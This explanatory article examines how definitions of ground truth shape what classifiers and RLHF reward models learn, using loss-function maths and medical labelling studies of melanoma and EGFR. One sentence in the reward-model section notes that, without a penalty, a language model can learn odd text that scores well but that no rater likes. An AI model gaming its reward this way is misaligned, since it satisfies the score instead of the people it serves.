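# How definitions of ground truth shape what reward models and classifiers learn

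## What is a ground truth, and how does a model learn from it?

Machine-learning researchers use the term *ground truth* for the set of labels they treat as correct when they train or test a model. A label is the recorded answer for one example, such as "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, "spam" for an email, or "the first reply is better" for a pair of chatbot responses. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. A reward model learns to score a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Both classifiers and reward models learn what their developers care about only through the labels, so if the developers change what counts as a correct label, the models learn something else.

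The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) note in *Position* that researchers in that field have used it since the 1960s for measurements taken at ground level, as opposed to interpretations of images taken from far above. If a satellite image suggests that a field contains wheat, someone can go there and check. Most labels in machine learning can't be checked this way. Nobody can directly observe how toxic a comment is or how helpful an answer was, so somebody has to choose a procedure to use instead.

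### Construct, operational definition and label

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use a person's height to introduce the distinction between a construct and its operational definition, which is routine in the social sciences but, they complain, largely missing from computer science. The *construct* is the thing one wants to know, in this case height, which most people would take to be the distance from the soles of the feet to the top of the head of someone standing upright. The *operational definition* is the procedure that turns the construct into a record, including who or what decides, on what evidence and by what rule. The label is the resulting record, such as 178 cm.

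Even measuring height requires choices, such as whether to include hair and shoes. Most people wouldn't count either as part of a person's height, but someone designing a doorway has good reason to include both. For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Each of these procedures is reasonable for some purpose, and each would put a different number in the file.

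Most of the constructs that interest developers are harder to measure than height, because nobody can observe them directly. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the unobserved construct and Y for the proxy label recorded in its place. A content moderator thinks about whether a comment is toxic (Y*), while the model predicts whether a rater, a person who supplies labels, marked it as toxic (Y). An employer wants to know how well someone will do a job, while the model predicts the score in a supervisor's review. The paper points out that studies comparing people with models usually score both against Y, even though the people were reasoning about Y*. Some of what these studies count as human error may therefore come from people judging the construct of interest instead of predicting its proxy.

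### Where ground truths come from

Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth results from choices like these. Somebody decides which sources of knowledge count, how to interpret the observations, which values to record, and who assigns and checks them. They write of *a* ground truth because different decisions would have produced a different one for the same task. They discuss four settings in which people produce ground truths: measurement, expert interpretation, crowds and synthetic data.

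Even direct measurement with instruments involves choices about what to count. A team that catalogued new impact craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if the archive held one image of the spot without the crater and a later image with it. The rule is sensible, but it excludes a crater that formed last year if no spacecraft had photographed the spot before then, however new the crater looks.

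Another Mars project shows how much a classifier's score can depend on the list of categories. To help plan the landing of the ExoMars rover, a team trained a classifier to label each pixel of satellite images as one of 14 types of surface. Högberg and colleagues report that it reached 74% accuracy, and that a newly trained classifier reached 92% after the team merged the 14 types into 5 broader ones. Barrett, Balme and colleagues (2020), who ran the project, give the same two figures in *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE*, but as mean intersection over union. This measure divides the area that both the model and the human raters assigned to a class by the area that either of them did, then averages the results over all classes. They also report that both figures came from a single run of the model.

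The model's accuracy rose from 74% to 92% because similar types of surface were merged, not because the model improved. Most of its mistakes were confusions between types that shade into one another on the ground, and merging them turned those mistakes into correct answers. On a sample of locations, the team found that 53% of the model's answers were correct when they judged single pixels, 72% when they judged the landscape of the area as a whole, and 88% when they also merged the types. Which of these is the model's real accuracy depends on what the rover's planners need to tell apart, so further inspection of Mars would not settle it.

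When instruments can't settle the correct label, developers turn to experts. One widely used practice dataset contains 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, with labels from an Audubon Society field guide. The guide classed each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or of unknown edibility and not recommended. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), the dataset has only two classes because its compilers combined the unknown species with the poisonous ones. That is the right choice for someone deciding which mushrooms to eat. But a toxicologist would be wrong to treat the classifier's output as the probability that a mushroom contains poison, because the model has learned to predict whether a mushroom is either poisonous or of unknown edibility. The file doesn't show which mushrooms were in the unknown group, so nobody can separate them again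 from the file alone. Medical labels have a different problem, because radiologists disagree with each other about the same scan, and one radiologist may read it differently the second time.

For tasks that need no special training, developers often hire crowds. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the photographs in ImageNet, an image dataset, by judging whether a named thing was in each picture. An image went into the dataset if enough workers agreed that it was. This procedure relies on workers in different countries meaning the same thing by the name, and it discards any remaining disagreement.

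Labels for synthetic data seem beyond dispute because somebody made each example to fit its label, but the examples may not resemble real ones. For instance, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test whether models and people can find them. The researchers know exactly where each nodule is, but they had to decide what a nodule looks like, so a detector that does well on artificial nodules may do worse on the ones patients have.

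Many practitioners would resist the general claim because they think a good dataset simply records natural facts, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Högberg and colleagues reply that anyone who goes through the steps behind a dataset will find points where another choice would have produced different labels. They reject the suggestion that experts work like neutral sensors, because experts contradict one another and themselves. They also argue that more data may well improve performance but wouldn't solve the problem, because it leaves the underlying choices in place.

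The reply is right, but it proves less than some of Högberg and colleagues' language suggests. They call the making of a ground truth "subjective", but a label can depend on a choice without the underlying fact depending on it. A poisonous mushroom is poisonous however people classify it, and some operational definitions identify poisonous mushrooms more accurately than others. How much the choices matter also varies a great deal. Measuring a thousand people in shoes instead of barefoot would change nearly every number but hardly change who is tall. For a particular dataset, the important question is how much its labels would change under another definition that a reasonable person could defend. This can be tested, and Högberg and colleagues themselves urge developers to build several ground truths for one problem and compare them.

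### Why the definition fixes what the model learns

A model learns from labels through the loss function, a formula that scores each of its outputs against the corresponding label. Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Classifiers commonly use log loss, also called cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to each class, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labeled class. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it is 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

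Suppose that, among inputs that look alike to the model, a fraction q carry the label "malignant", and that the model outputs the same probability s for all of them. Its average loss is

−[q ln s + (1 − q) ln(1 − s)]

and the slope of that expression, as s changes, is (s − q) / (s(1 − s)). The slope is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it, so the loss has one lowest point, at s = q. Statisticians call a loss with this property *strictly proper*, and Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, set out the general version for any number of classes. The best possible output is therefore the probability of the label given the input. The construct does not appear anywhere in the formula.

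Suppose ten skin lesions look so similar in photographs that a model cannot tell them apart. Doctors looking at the photographs call seven malignant, while pathologists examining biopsies of the same lesions under a microscope find cancer in four. (These numbers are invented, but researchers have made the comparison on real images.) For each lesion, the model's ideal estimate of the probability of cancer is 0.7 if it learns from the doctors' labels and 0.4 if it learns from the biopsy results. If the clinic classifies any lesion with a probability above 0.5 as malignant, all ten will be classified as malignant under the model trained on the doctors' labels and benign under the one trained on biopsy results.

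| Model's output | Average log loss on the doctors' labels | Average log loss on the biopsy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Each model's output scores best against the kind of labels it trained on. It is also perfectly calibrated against them, meaning that the predicted probability matches the observed frequency, so a developer who tests a model only on those labels will find no problem. More data would not close the 0.3 gap between the models, because they are correctly estimating different quantities. With ten thousand such lesions, the doctors' model would settle closer to 0.7 and the biopsy model closer to 0.4.

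The two definitions lead to opposite decisions only when the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Silva Filho and colleagues set the threshold by dividing the harm of a false alarm by the combined harm of one false alarm and one miss. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and both models now classify all ten lesions as malignant. So a disputed ground truth may do no visible harm in one clinic and a good deal in another that uses the same model with a different threshold. A doctor who reads the probability itself will see the difference in both clinics.

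### Random error, systematic error and a different target

Only some gaps between labels and truth average out, although people often call any gap "noise", which suggests that it will. For example, if someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler, the angle of the ruler and the coarseness of its marks will push some readings up and others down. Jacobs and Wallach note that the average converges on the true height, provided the ruler is not biased.

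Random error in a classifier's labels behaves a little differently. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, study what happens when each label has some chance w of flipping to a wrong one. A flexible model that trains with a strictly proper loss then heads for the probability of the recorded label, flips included. With two classes, a true probability q becomes

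(1 − 2w)q + w

so that with a 20% flip rate 0.4 turns into 0.44 and 0.9 turns into 0.74. Flips pull every probability towards 0.5 and, as long as w is below one half, never across it. Decisions at a threshold of 0.5 therefore survive, while the probabilities themselves are wrong, and a clinic with a threshold of 0.8 would now pass over the lesion at 0.9. In a small experiment with artificial data, Olmin and Lindsten found that a network that trained on clean labels got 99.2% of clean test cases right, and one that trained with a fifth of its labels open to flipping got 98.4%, with visibly less confidence. Their result also rules something out for the ten lesions. No amount of random flipping of this kind turns 0.4 into 0.7.

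Systematic error shifts measurements in a consistent direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites which found that both men and women overstate their height, men more often and by more. Averaging a million such profiles gives a precise but wrong estimate of average height. If researchers know the size of the exaggeration, they can subtract it, because everybody agrees that the profiles were supposed to report people's actual height.

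A label can also accurately measure something other than the intended target. Someone's sitting height, taken carefully with a good tape, contains no error, but nobody can correct it into standing height without measuring the person again. Guerdan and colleagues use the term *target variable bias* for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label that stands in for it. The term covers both the exaggerated profile and the wrong kind of height, but it helps to distinguish them because they need different remedies.

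The doctors' seven out of ten could be a systematic error or an accurate label, depending on the construct. If the construct is the presence of cancer in the tissue, and we accept the biopsy as the better check, the doctors systematically overestimate cancer. If it is whether a careful doctor would want the lesion removed, their labels are accurate and the biopsies measure something else. The data are identical in both cases, so someone has to specify what the model is for.

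### How reward models learn from comparisons

Most requests to a chatbot have no list of correct answers to train on. But people can fairly easily say which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons for training. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) traces the method from work on games and robotics in 2017, through text summarisation in 2020, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

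Lambert sets out the steps in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject. Developers start with a language model they have trained to follow instructions using examples of good responses. They collect two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. The developers then train a reward model on thousands of these choices, which are called preference data. The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score.

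Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If response A has the score r_A and response B has the score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. If the chosen response is two points ahead the loss is 0.13, and if it is two points behind the loss is 2.13, so training pushes the scores of chosen responses up relative to the rejected ones.

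This is log loss again, with the rater's choice as the label, and the result about the ten lesions also applies here. If raters prefer A to B seven times in ten, the ideal reward model scores A higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. Suppose the two responses stay the same, but different rater instructions (the written question and criteria that tell raters how to judge) reduce A's share to four in ten. The ideal model then scores A 0.41 points lower than B.

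In the last step, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's responses drift away from those of the model it started as. Without some restraint like this, a language model can learn to produce odd text that scores well but that no rater would like. The raters take no part in this step, so their judgement reaches the language model only through the scores.

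Gehrmann adds that a reward model's scores have to reflect much more than the quality of the prose, including whether the language model was right to refuse a request. Whether a refusal is right depends on the application and on the policies of the organisation that runs it, which ties the reward model to that organisation. Two companies with different policies could show the same pair of responses to equally careful raters and collect opposite labels, each correct under that company's instructions.

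Comparisons also leave out information. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives shown. All of the responses may be wrong. Some early projects asked raters how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a win or loss before training. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, their choices don't determine how scores on different prompts relate to each other.

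With enough data, we can estimate how often raters prefer one response to another among the pairs they compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training recovers these probabilities when some set of scores could have produced them. When no such scores exist, training finds the closest fit, giving the most weight to the most common pairs. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, perhaps because a different quality stands out in each pair. To match these preferences, A would have to score about 0.85 points above B, B the same amount above C, and C the same amount above A, which is impossible. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance of either response being preferred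 in each pair, even though the raters had clear preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues also derive the ideal score for cases where the winners and losers come independently from two sources, as when a developer skips the raters and generates "good" responses with one model and "bad" responses with another. The ideal score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good source's probability of writing a given response and the bad source's. A developer who builds preference data this way has defined "better" as "more like the output of the first model", and the reward model will learn to score responses by that definition.

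## Should a skin-cancer classifier learn from doctors or from biopsies?

The ten skin lesions in the previous section were imaginary, but developers of medical software face the same choice with real ones. A dermatologist can judge by eye whether a mole is melanoma, the skin cancer that causes the most deaths. A pathologist can examine a piece of the mole, a biopsy, under a microscope. Medical researchers call the test or judgement they check a diagnosis against the *reference standard*, and for melanoma it is normally the biopsy. But biopsies are expensive, and many photographs of moles don't come with one. Developers have therefore often tested their classifiers on biopsied lesions but trained them partly on images that doctors had labelled without a biopsy.

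### An experiment that changed only the labels

Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) measured how this affects a classifier in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*. They collected 804 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. According to the biopsies, 402 showed melanomas and 402 showed nevi (moles). Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals then classified the photographs in online questionnaires. About 21 dermatologists judged each image, and their majority vote became its second label.

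Every image had two labels, so the researchers could change the ground truth without changing the images. They took ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network already trained on everyday photographs from ImageNet, and trained it further on either the doctors' labels or the biopsy labels. They then tested each version against both sets of labels.

The test set contained 384 of the images, 188 melanomas and 196 moles. The researchers left the others out of testing because some might have shown the same lesion twice, which could have put one lesion in both the training and test sets. They divided the 384 images into four parts. For each part, they trained a network on the remaining images and tested it on that part. They then repeated the procedure ten times. An output of 0.5 or more counted as melanoma.

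The results form a cross-definition table, with a score for each pairing of training labels and test labels. Sensitivity is the share of lesions labelled melanoma that the network classified as melanoma, and specificity is the share of lesions labelled as moles that it classified as moles.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' labels | Doctors' labels | 75.03% | 76.76% | 73.00% |
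| Doctors' labels | Biopsy labels | 64.24% | 69.65% | 59.05% |
| Biopsy labels | Doctors' labels | 64.53% | 64.31% | 64.79% |
| Biopsy labels | Biopsy labels | 73.80% | 75.98% | 71.85% |

Each network's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points when the test labels came from the other source. A developer who had only the doctors' labels would have reported 75% accuracy and could not have discovered that it was 64% against the biopsy labels.

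The doctor-trained network was about as good at finding melanoma as the doctors. On the test images, the doctors' majority vote matched the biopsy for 135 of the 188 melanomas (71.8% sensitivity) and 115 of the 196 moles (58.7% specificity). Measured against the biopsies, the network had a sensitivity of 69.7% and a specificity of 59.1%, so both it and the doctors mistook about four in ten harmless moles for melanoma.

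### Where the two networks differ

The doctors' labels and the biopsy labels agree on 250 of the 384 test images, or 65.1%. Suppose that the doctor-trained network's mistakes had nothing to do with whether the two labels agreed. It would then match the biopsy in two situations: when it matched the doctors and the labels agreed, and when it contradicted the doctors and the labels disagreed. Its accuracy on the biopsy labels would be

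0.7503 × 0.651 + 0.2497 × 0.349 = 0.576

The actual figure was 64.2%, nearly seven points higher, so the two targets must share some signal that the network picked up.

The published averages are enough to work out where that signal lies. Let a be the network's accuracy on the 250 images with matching labels, and let d be the share of the 134 disputed images on which it gave the doctors' answer. There are only two possible answers, so on the rest of the disputed images it gave the biopsy's answer. Therefore

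0.651a + 0.349d = 0.7503

0.651a + 0.349(1 − d) = 0.6424

which gives a = 0.80 and d = 0.65. The same calculation for the biopsy-trained network gives an accuracy of 0.79 on the undisputed images, and it gave the biopsy's answer on 63% of the disputed ones.

The choice of labels therefore made almost no difference on the images where doctors and biopsies agreed. On the 134 disputed images, the doctor-trained network gave the doctors' answer 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the biopsy-trained network. The two networks must have disagreed on at least 38 of these images in an average run, or one in ten of the whole test set. The biopsy-trained network also matched the biopsy on most of the disputed images, using the same photographs that a majority of the dermatologists had misdiagnosed.

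### Is "label noise" the right name?

Hekler and colleagues describe the doctors' labels as "label noise", but they also write of a "systematic error", which fits their results much better.

The dermatologists' departures from the biopsies must follow patterns that are visible in the photographs, and the network trained on the doctors' labels learned those patterns. If the doctors' labels were just the biopsy labels with 35% flipped at random, nothing in a photograph would indicate whether its label had been flipped, so even a perfect melanoma detector could be expected to match only about 65% of them. The doctor-trained network matched 75%. Random flips should also have made that network score better on the biopsy labels than on the labels it trained on, because, as Olmin and Lindsten showed, a network can learn to put its predicted probabilities on the correct side of 0.5 despite this kind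 of noise. Instead, it scored eleven points worse on the biopsy labels.

As with the ten imaginary lesions, these patterns are errors only if the construct is cancer in the tissue. The doctors' vote is then a proxy label, as health spending sometimes is for health need. If the construct is what a group of dermatologists would conclude from a photograph, the biopsy-trained network is instead wrong, about 35% of the time. The table shows how far apart the two definitions are, but it gives no basis for choosing between them. The similar losses in both directions don't mean that the two are equally good guides to cancer.

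The size of the gap is less certain than Hekler and colleagues' narrow confidence intervals suggest. Those intervals, such as 74.39% to 75.66% for the first row, come from repeated runs on the same 384 images. With a different sample of that size, each accuracy could easily move by four points. The difference between 75.03% and 73.80% is therefore weak evidence for their suggestion that biopsy results are slightly harder to learn than doctors' opinions. The ten-point losses are harder to explain by chance.

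The researchers tested only one architecture, although they expect others to behave similarly. The doctors judged pictures in a questionnaire, and junior doctors completed 92 of the 144 questionnaires. Dermatologists came closer to the biopsy results in two earlier studies that the paper cites, with average sensitivities of 82% and 87%. Most importantly, every lesion in the dataset had looked suspicious enough to biopsy. Doctors and pathologists would presumably agree more often about ordinary moles, so the gap would probably be smaller in a dataset that included them.

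### When one biopsy labels many tumours

In some medical datasets, researchers have labelled unsampled tissue with biopsy results from other tissue. *Quality over quantity* (Rodríguez Sánchez, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2026) studied this practice in models that use CT scans to predict whether a tumour has a mutation in the gene EGFR. The mutation matters because some cancer drugs target it. A patient whose cancer has spread may have ten visible tumours, of which doctors biopsy one. Most earlier studies gave that tumour's result to all the others, but EGFR status can vary within one patient. The paper cites an analysis of more than 15,000 paired samples, in which the two samples differed about 16% of the time.

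The researchers checked the pathology reports of 1,646 patients at the Netherlands Cancer Institute to find out which tumour each biopsy came from. They then trained one model on all 9,222 tumours in the training set, most of them with inherited labels, and another on only the 757 biopsied tumours. They also trained ten models on random samples of 757 tumours from the full set, to separate the effect of label quality from that of data quantity.

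The models were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen tumour with the mutation higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test tumours | Trained on all 9,222 | Trained on 757 from the full set (average) | Trained on the 757 biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same institute, all 2,251 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Same institute, only the 181 biopsied | 0.53 | not reported | 0.67 |
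| Public lung-cancer dataset, 482 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The paper's full title says that models trained on biopsied tumours "outperform" those trained on all tumours, but this is true of only some of these comparisons. On the public dataset, the biopsy-only model beat the average model trained on the same amount of data, but only tied with one trained on twelve times as much. On the institute's full test set, it lost. At least by these measures, having many more labels made up for some of them being wrong.

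The first two rows resemble the skin-cancer result. About 92% of the institute's test tumours had inherited labels, and the model that learned mainly from inherited labels did better on that set. The biopsy-only model did better on the tumours that doctors had biopsied. This is weaker evidence than Hekler's, because only 18 of the 181 biopsied tumours had the mutation and the confidence intervals overlap. The comparison also changed more than the labels, since doctors don't choose at random which tumours to biopsy. The biopsied tumours may differ from the rest in size or position.

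An inherited label records whether a patient's biopsy found the mutation, which is enough if that is what an oncologist wants to know. But it is only a guess about whether one particular tumour in the liver has the mutation.

### How often pathologists agree

A pathologist still has to interpret a biopsy. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) tested how consistently pathologists do so. Elmore had the idea after her own skin biopsy received three different readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. In the study, 187 pathologists from ten US states diagnosed 240 biopsies. For each case, between 36 and 39 of them examined the same glass slide. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists looked at their slides again without being told they had seen them before.

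The pathologists used an average of ten different terms for each case. The researchers sorted these terms into five classes according to the treatment they implied, then compared the pathologists' answers with the consensus of three experienced specialists.

| Class | Example | Matched the specialists | Same pathologist chose the same class again |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary mole | 92% | 77% |
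| II | Moderately abnormal mole | 25% | 35% |
| III | Melanoma in situ (not yet invasive) | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

(The third column groups cases by the specialists' diagnosis, and the fourth by the pathologist's own first reading.)

These figures make the biopsy look worse than it is in everyday practice, because the researchers chose many difficult cases. Class I made up 10% of their sample but 83% of the diagnoses in a large American health plan. After adjusting for this, Elmore and colleagues estimate that the specialists would confirm 82.8% of ordinary diagnoses. Many disagreements were between neighbouring classes. When the specialists diagnosed invasive melanoma, the other pathologists put it in one of the two lowest classes in 481 of 4,452 readings (11%).

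A larger set of suspicious lesions better shows how much this matters for Hekler's experiment. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, including several researchers from that experiment, asked eight expert pathologists to review 792 lesions from eight German hospitals. The pathologists classified each lesion as invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, mole or something else. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was "melanoma in situ". The panel's final label differed from the original hospital pathologist's in 118 cases (14.9%).

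Only 38 of those changes moved a lesion between mole and either kind of melanoma, about 5% of the total. If the biopsy labels in Hekler's test set were equally reliable, a panel would have changed about 20 of them, but the doctors and biopsies disagreed on 134. Mistakes by individual pathologists therefore probably explain only a small part of the disagreement.

### Panels and composite standards

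Most conditions have no single test that is free of error. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) makes this point in a review of one common substitute, a panel of experts. A panel reduces the influence of any one member's mistakes, but somebody has to decide who sits on it and what happens when its members disagree.

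The rule for breaking ties can push labels toward a particular diagnosis. In 72 cases in the German study, fewer than five of the eight pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, so Haggenmüller and colleagues used the answer of the most experienced one. That pathologist diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven, and 37 of the 72 cases received that label. It would also be reasonable to leave undecided cases out or to choose the more severe diagnosis, as Elmore and colleagues did when two answers were equally common in their study, but a classifier would learn slightly different boundaries from each rule.

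Elmore and colleagues compared three standards based on people's opinions: the panel of three, the most common answer among 74 pathologists with specialist training in skin, and the most common answer among all 187. The results varied, but more than 40% of readings in classes II, III and IV differed from the standard whichever one they used.

When a panel's opinion is the ground truth, a comparison between people and software measures how well each agrees with the panel. In *Scale-Aware Transformers for Diagnosing Melanocytic Lesions*, Wu, Mehta and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on slides from Elmore's study and found that it performed about as well as the 187 pathologists. Both were scored against the diagnoses of the same three specialists. The classifier had trained on those specialists' diagnoses of other slides, while Elmore and colleagues had given the pathologists no standard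 definitions to follow. The comparison shows that the software could reproduce the panel's opinion as well as practising pathologists could, but not which of them would better predict what happens to patients.

Another option is a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. For example, *Addressing the need for economic modelling*, a 2026 guide to reporting studies of diagnostic tests, describes how doctors diagnose one kind of bacterial pneumonia by combining results from blood, sputum and other samples. Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett’s neoplasia*, used a composite of expert judgement and biopsies to train software that looks for early cancer in the oesophagus. They labelled an image as cancerous or precancerous if experts saw a lesion and the tissue later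 confirmed it, and as clear if experts saw no lesion and every random biopsy was negative.

Requiring both kinds of evidence makes each label more trustworthy, but it leaves out the cases where they conflict. A patient with no visible lesion and a positive biopsy fits neither definition. The same rule would remove all 134 disputed images from Hekler's test set, and the two networks would then score 80% and 79%. The choice between doctors and biopsies would seem unimportant because the rule had excluded the images it affects.

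In *Seeing the random forest through the decision trees*, Gonzalez, Saha and colleagues (2023) defend pathologists' opinions as the best available ground truth for tissue diagnosis. They argue that pathologists wrote the criteria for each disease, based on features pathologists can recognise, so it makes sense to ask them, preferably several experts together, whether a slide meets those criteria. The argument is sound, and some disagreement among pathologists doesn't defeat it. But it only shows that pathologists can judge whether a lesion meets the current definition of melanoma, not whether that definition picks out the lesions that would harm someone. For predicting how patients will fare, Gonzalez and colleagues themselves point to follow-up data as the standard.

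### Cancers that would never cause harm

Adewole Adamson, a dermatologist, and Gilbert Welch, who studies cancer screening, raised this problem in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. According to extracts in Healthcare IT News, they distinguish two meanings of "cancer". Patients and their doctors care about a process that will cause symptoms and eventually death if untreated. Pathologists define cancer by how the tissue looks at one moment. Some tumours meet only the pathologists' definition, and finding one of these is called *overdiagnosis*. The patient then goes through treatment that could not have helped.

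A classifier that learns from pathologists' labels learns the second definition. Adamson and Welch accept that it will probably be more consistent than people, but say that its diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". They also worry that software, by making it cheap to examine more people and more tissue, creates more opportunities to find harmless cancers.

The evidence that this happens with melanoma is fairly strong, though some of it is less direct. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reports that diagnoses of melanoma in situ have risen sharply in several rich countries without a proportional rise in deaths. That could also happen if melanoma were becoming more common while treatment improved. But pathologists have also changed how they read the same tissue. In a Massachusetts General Hospital study described in *Melanoma Diagnosis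 in the Mihm Era*, pathologists re-read slides from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis, and classified about a third of the lesions once diagnosed as abnormal moles as melanomas. Some of the original diagnoses may have been mistakes, and re-reading a slide can't show which lesions would have spread.

*Impact of alternative diagnostic labels for melanoma in situ*, the plan for a trial of different names for the condition, also attributes part of the rise to a lower threshold for diagnosis. It adds that melanoma in situ raises the risk of invasive melanoma but doesn't always come before it. A changing threshold means that "biopsy-confirmed" has no fixed definition. Two classifiers trained on biopsy labels from different decades could disagree about the same mole even if every pathologist had followed the criteria of the time.

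In a 2020 Miami Herald opinion article, *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch propose keeping disagreement in the labels. A diverse panel would review each biopsy and place it in one of three categories: everyone says cancer, everyone says not cancer, or the panel disagrees. Adamson and Welch expect patients in the third category to do better than those in the first, and think some in the third could consider milder treatment. *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System for Management of Lesions* discusses the proposal alongside expert consensus, special stains and molecular tests, and finds it unclear which would give the best training labels.

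The proposal is hard to apply consistently because the size of the middle category depends on the number of pathologists on the panel. The eight pathologists in the German study disagreed about 368 of 792 lesions, though fewer would count under this scheme because some of those disagreements were only about the type of cancer. The count would have been lower with two pathologists and higher with twenty. "Disagreement" would need a fixed panel size, or a threshold such as two dissenting votes, to mean the same thing in two datasets. The category would also still record pathologists' opinions, and only follow-up of the patients could show whether their disagreements predict a milder disease.

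### The people who never have a biopsy

Doctors don't biopsy every mole, so a dataset that requires a biopsy result contains only the suspicious ones. This distorts the measured accuracy of a test, an effect statisticians call *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Most of those with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of those with a normal scan do.

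| Scan result | Biopsy finds cancer | Biopsy finds no cancer | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (100 people) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Normal (400 people) | 5 | 35 | 360 |

If researchers count only the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. It was negative for 35 of the 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58%.

To estimate the figures for all 500, we can assume that the people who had a biopsy are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Then about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans (two thirds) would have cancer, as would 50 of the 400 with normal scans (one in eight). The sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%, and the specificity rises to 350/383, or 91%. On these estimates, the scan misses far more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than it seemed to among the people who had a biopsy.

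But the assumption behind this correction may be wrong. Doctors may have biopsied those 40 people with normal scans because something else worried them, such as a lump. If none of the other 360 had cancer, the sensitivity would be 93% after all, while the specificity would still be about 92%. The corrected sensitivity is also based on very few people. If three of the 40 had cancer instead of five, it would be 69% instead of 57%. We can't tell from the biopsies alone which figure is right, because that depends on people who never had one.

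Giving everyone a biopsy would solve the statistical problem, but *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that using the same standard for every patient may be unethical. Researchers often use a different standard for people with negative results. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives the example of breast cancer screening, where researchers check positive mammograms against tissue and negative ones against two years of follow-up. This includes people whom a biopsy-only dataset leaves out, but a slow cancer that stays hidden for two years counts as a correct negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positives than for negatives makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high.

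The same bias appears in software for other cancers. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing*, a 2026 review of tests for thyroid nodules, found that this was the most common source of bias in the studies it covered, since tissue results were generally available only for nodules that surgeons had removed. The review concludes that models trained and tested on these patients probably appear to perform better than they would in ordinary use.

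Selective biopsy affects what a classifier learns as well as how it scores. Half of Hekler's 804 lesions were melanomas. Suppose a network trained on such a balanced set gives a lesion an 80% probability of melanoma, or odds of 4 to 1. In a clinic where 5% of lesions are melanomas, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same appearance implies odds of 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. Even this correction wrongly assumes that the clinic's moles look like those in the training set, which lacks the most ordinary-looking moles because doctors don't biopsy them.

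### Matching the label to the decision

Biopsy labels are the best choice for a classifier meant to predict what a pathologist would find in the tissue. In Hekler's study, training on biopsies instead of doctors' votes raised accuracy on that task from 64% to 74%. For the difficult classes between clearly benign and clearly malignant, a panel's diagnosis is better than one pathologist's. If the software will be used on ordinary moles, the developer should also include lesions that nobody biopsied, labeled by follow-up instead of tissue.

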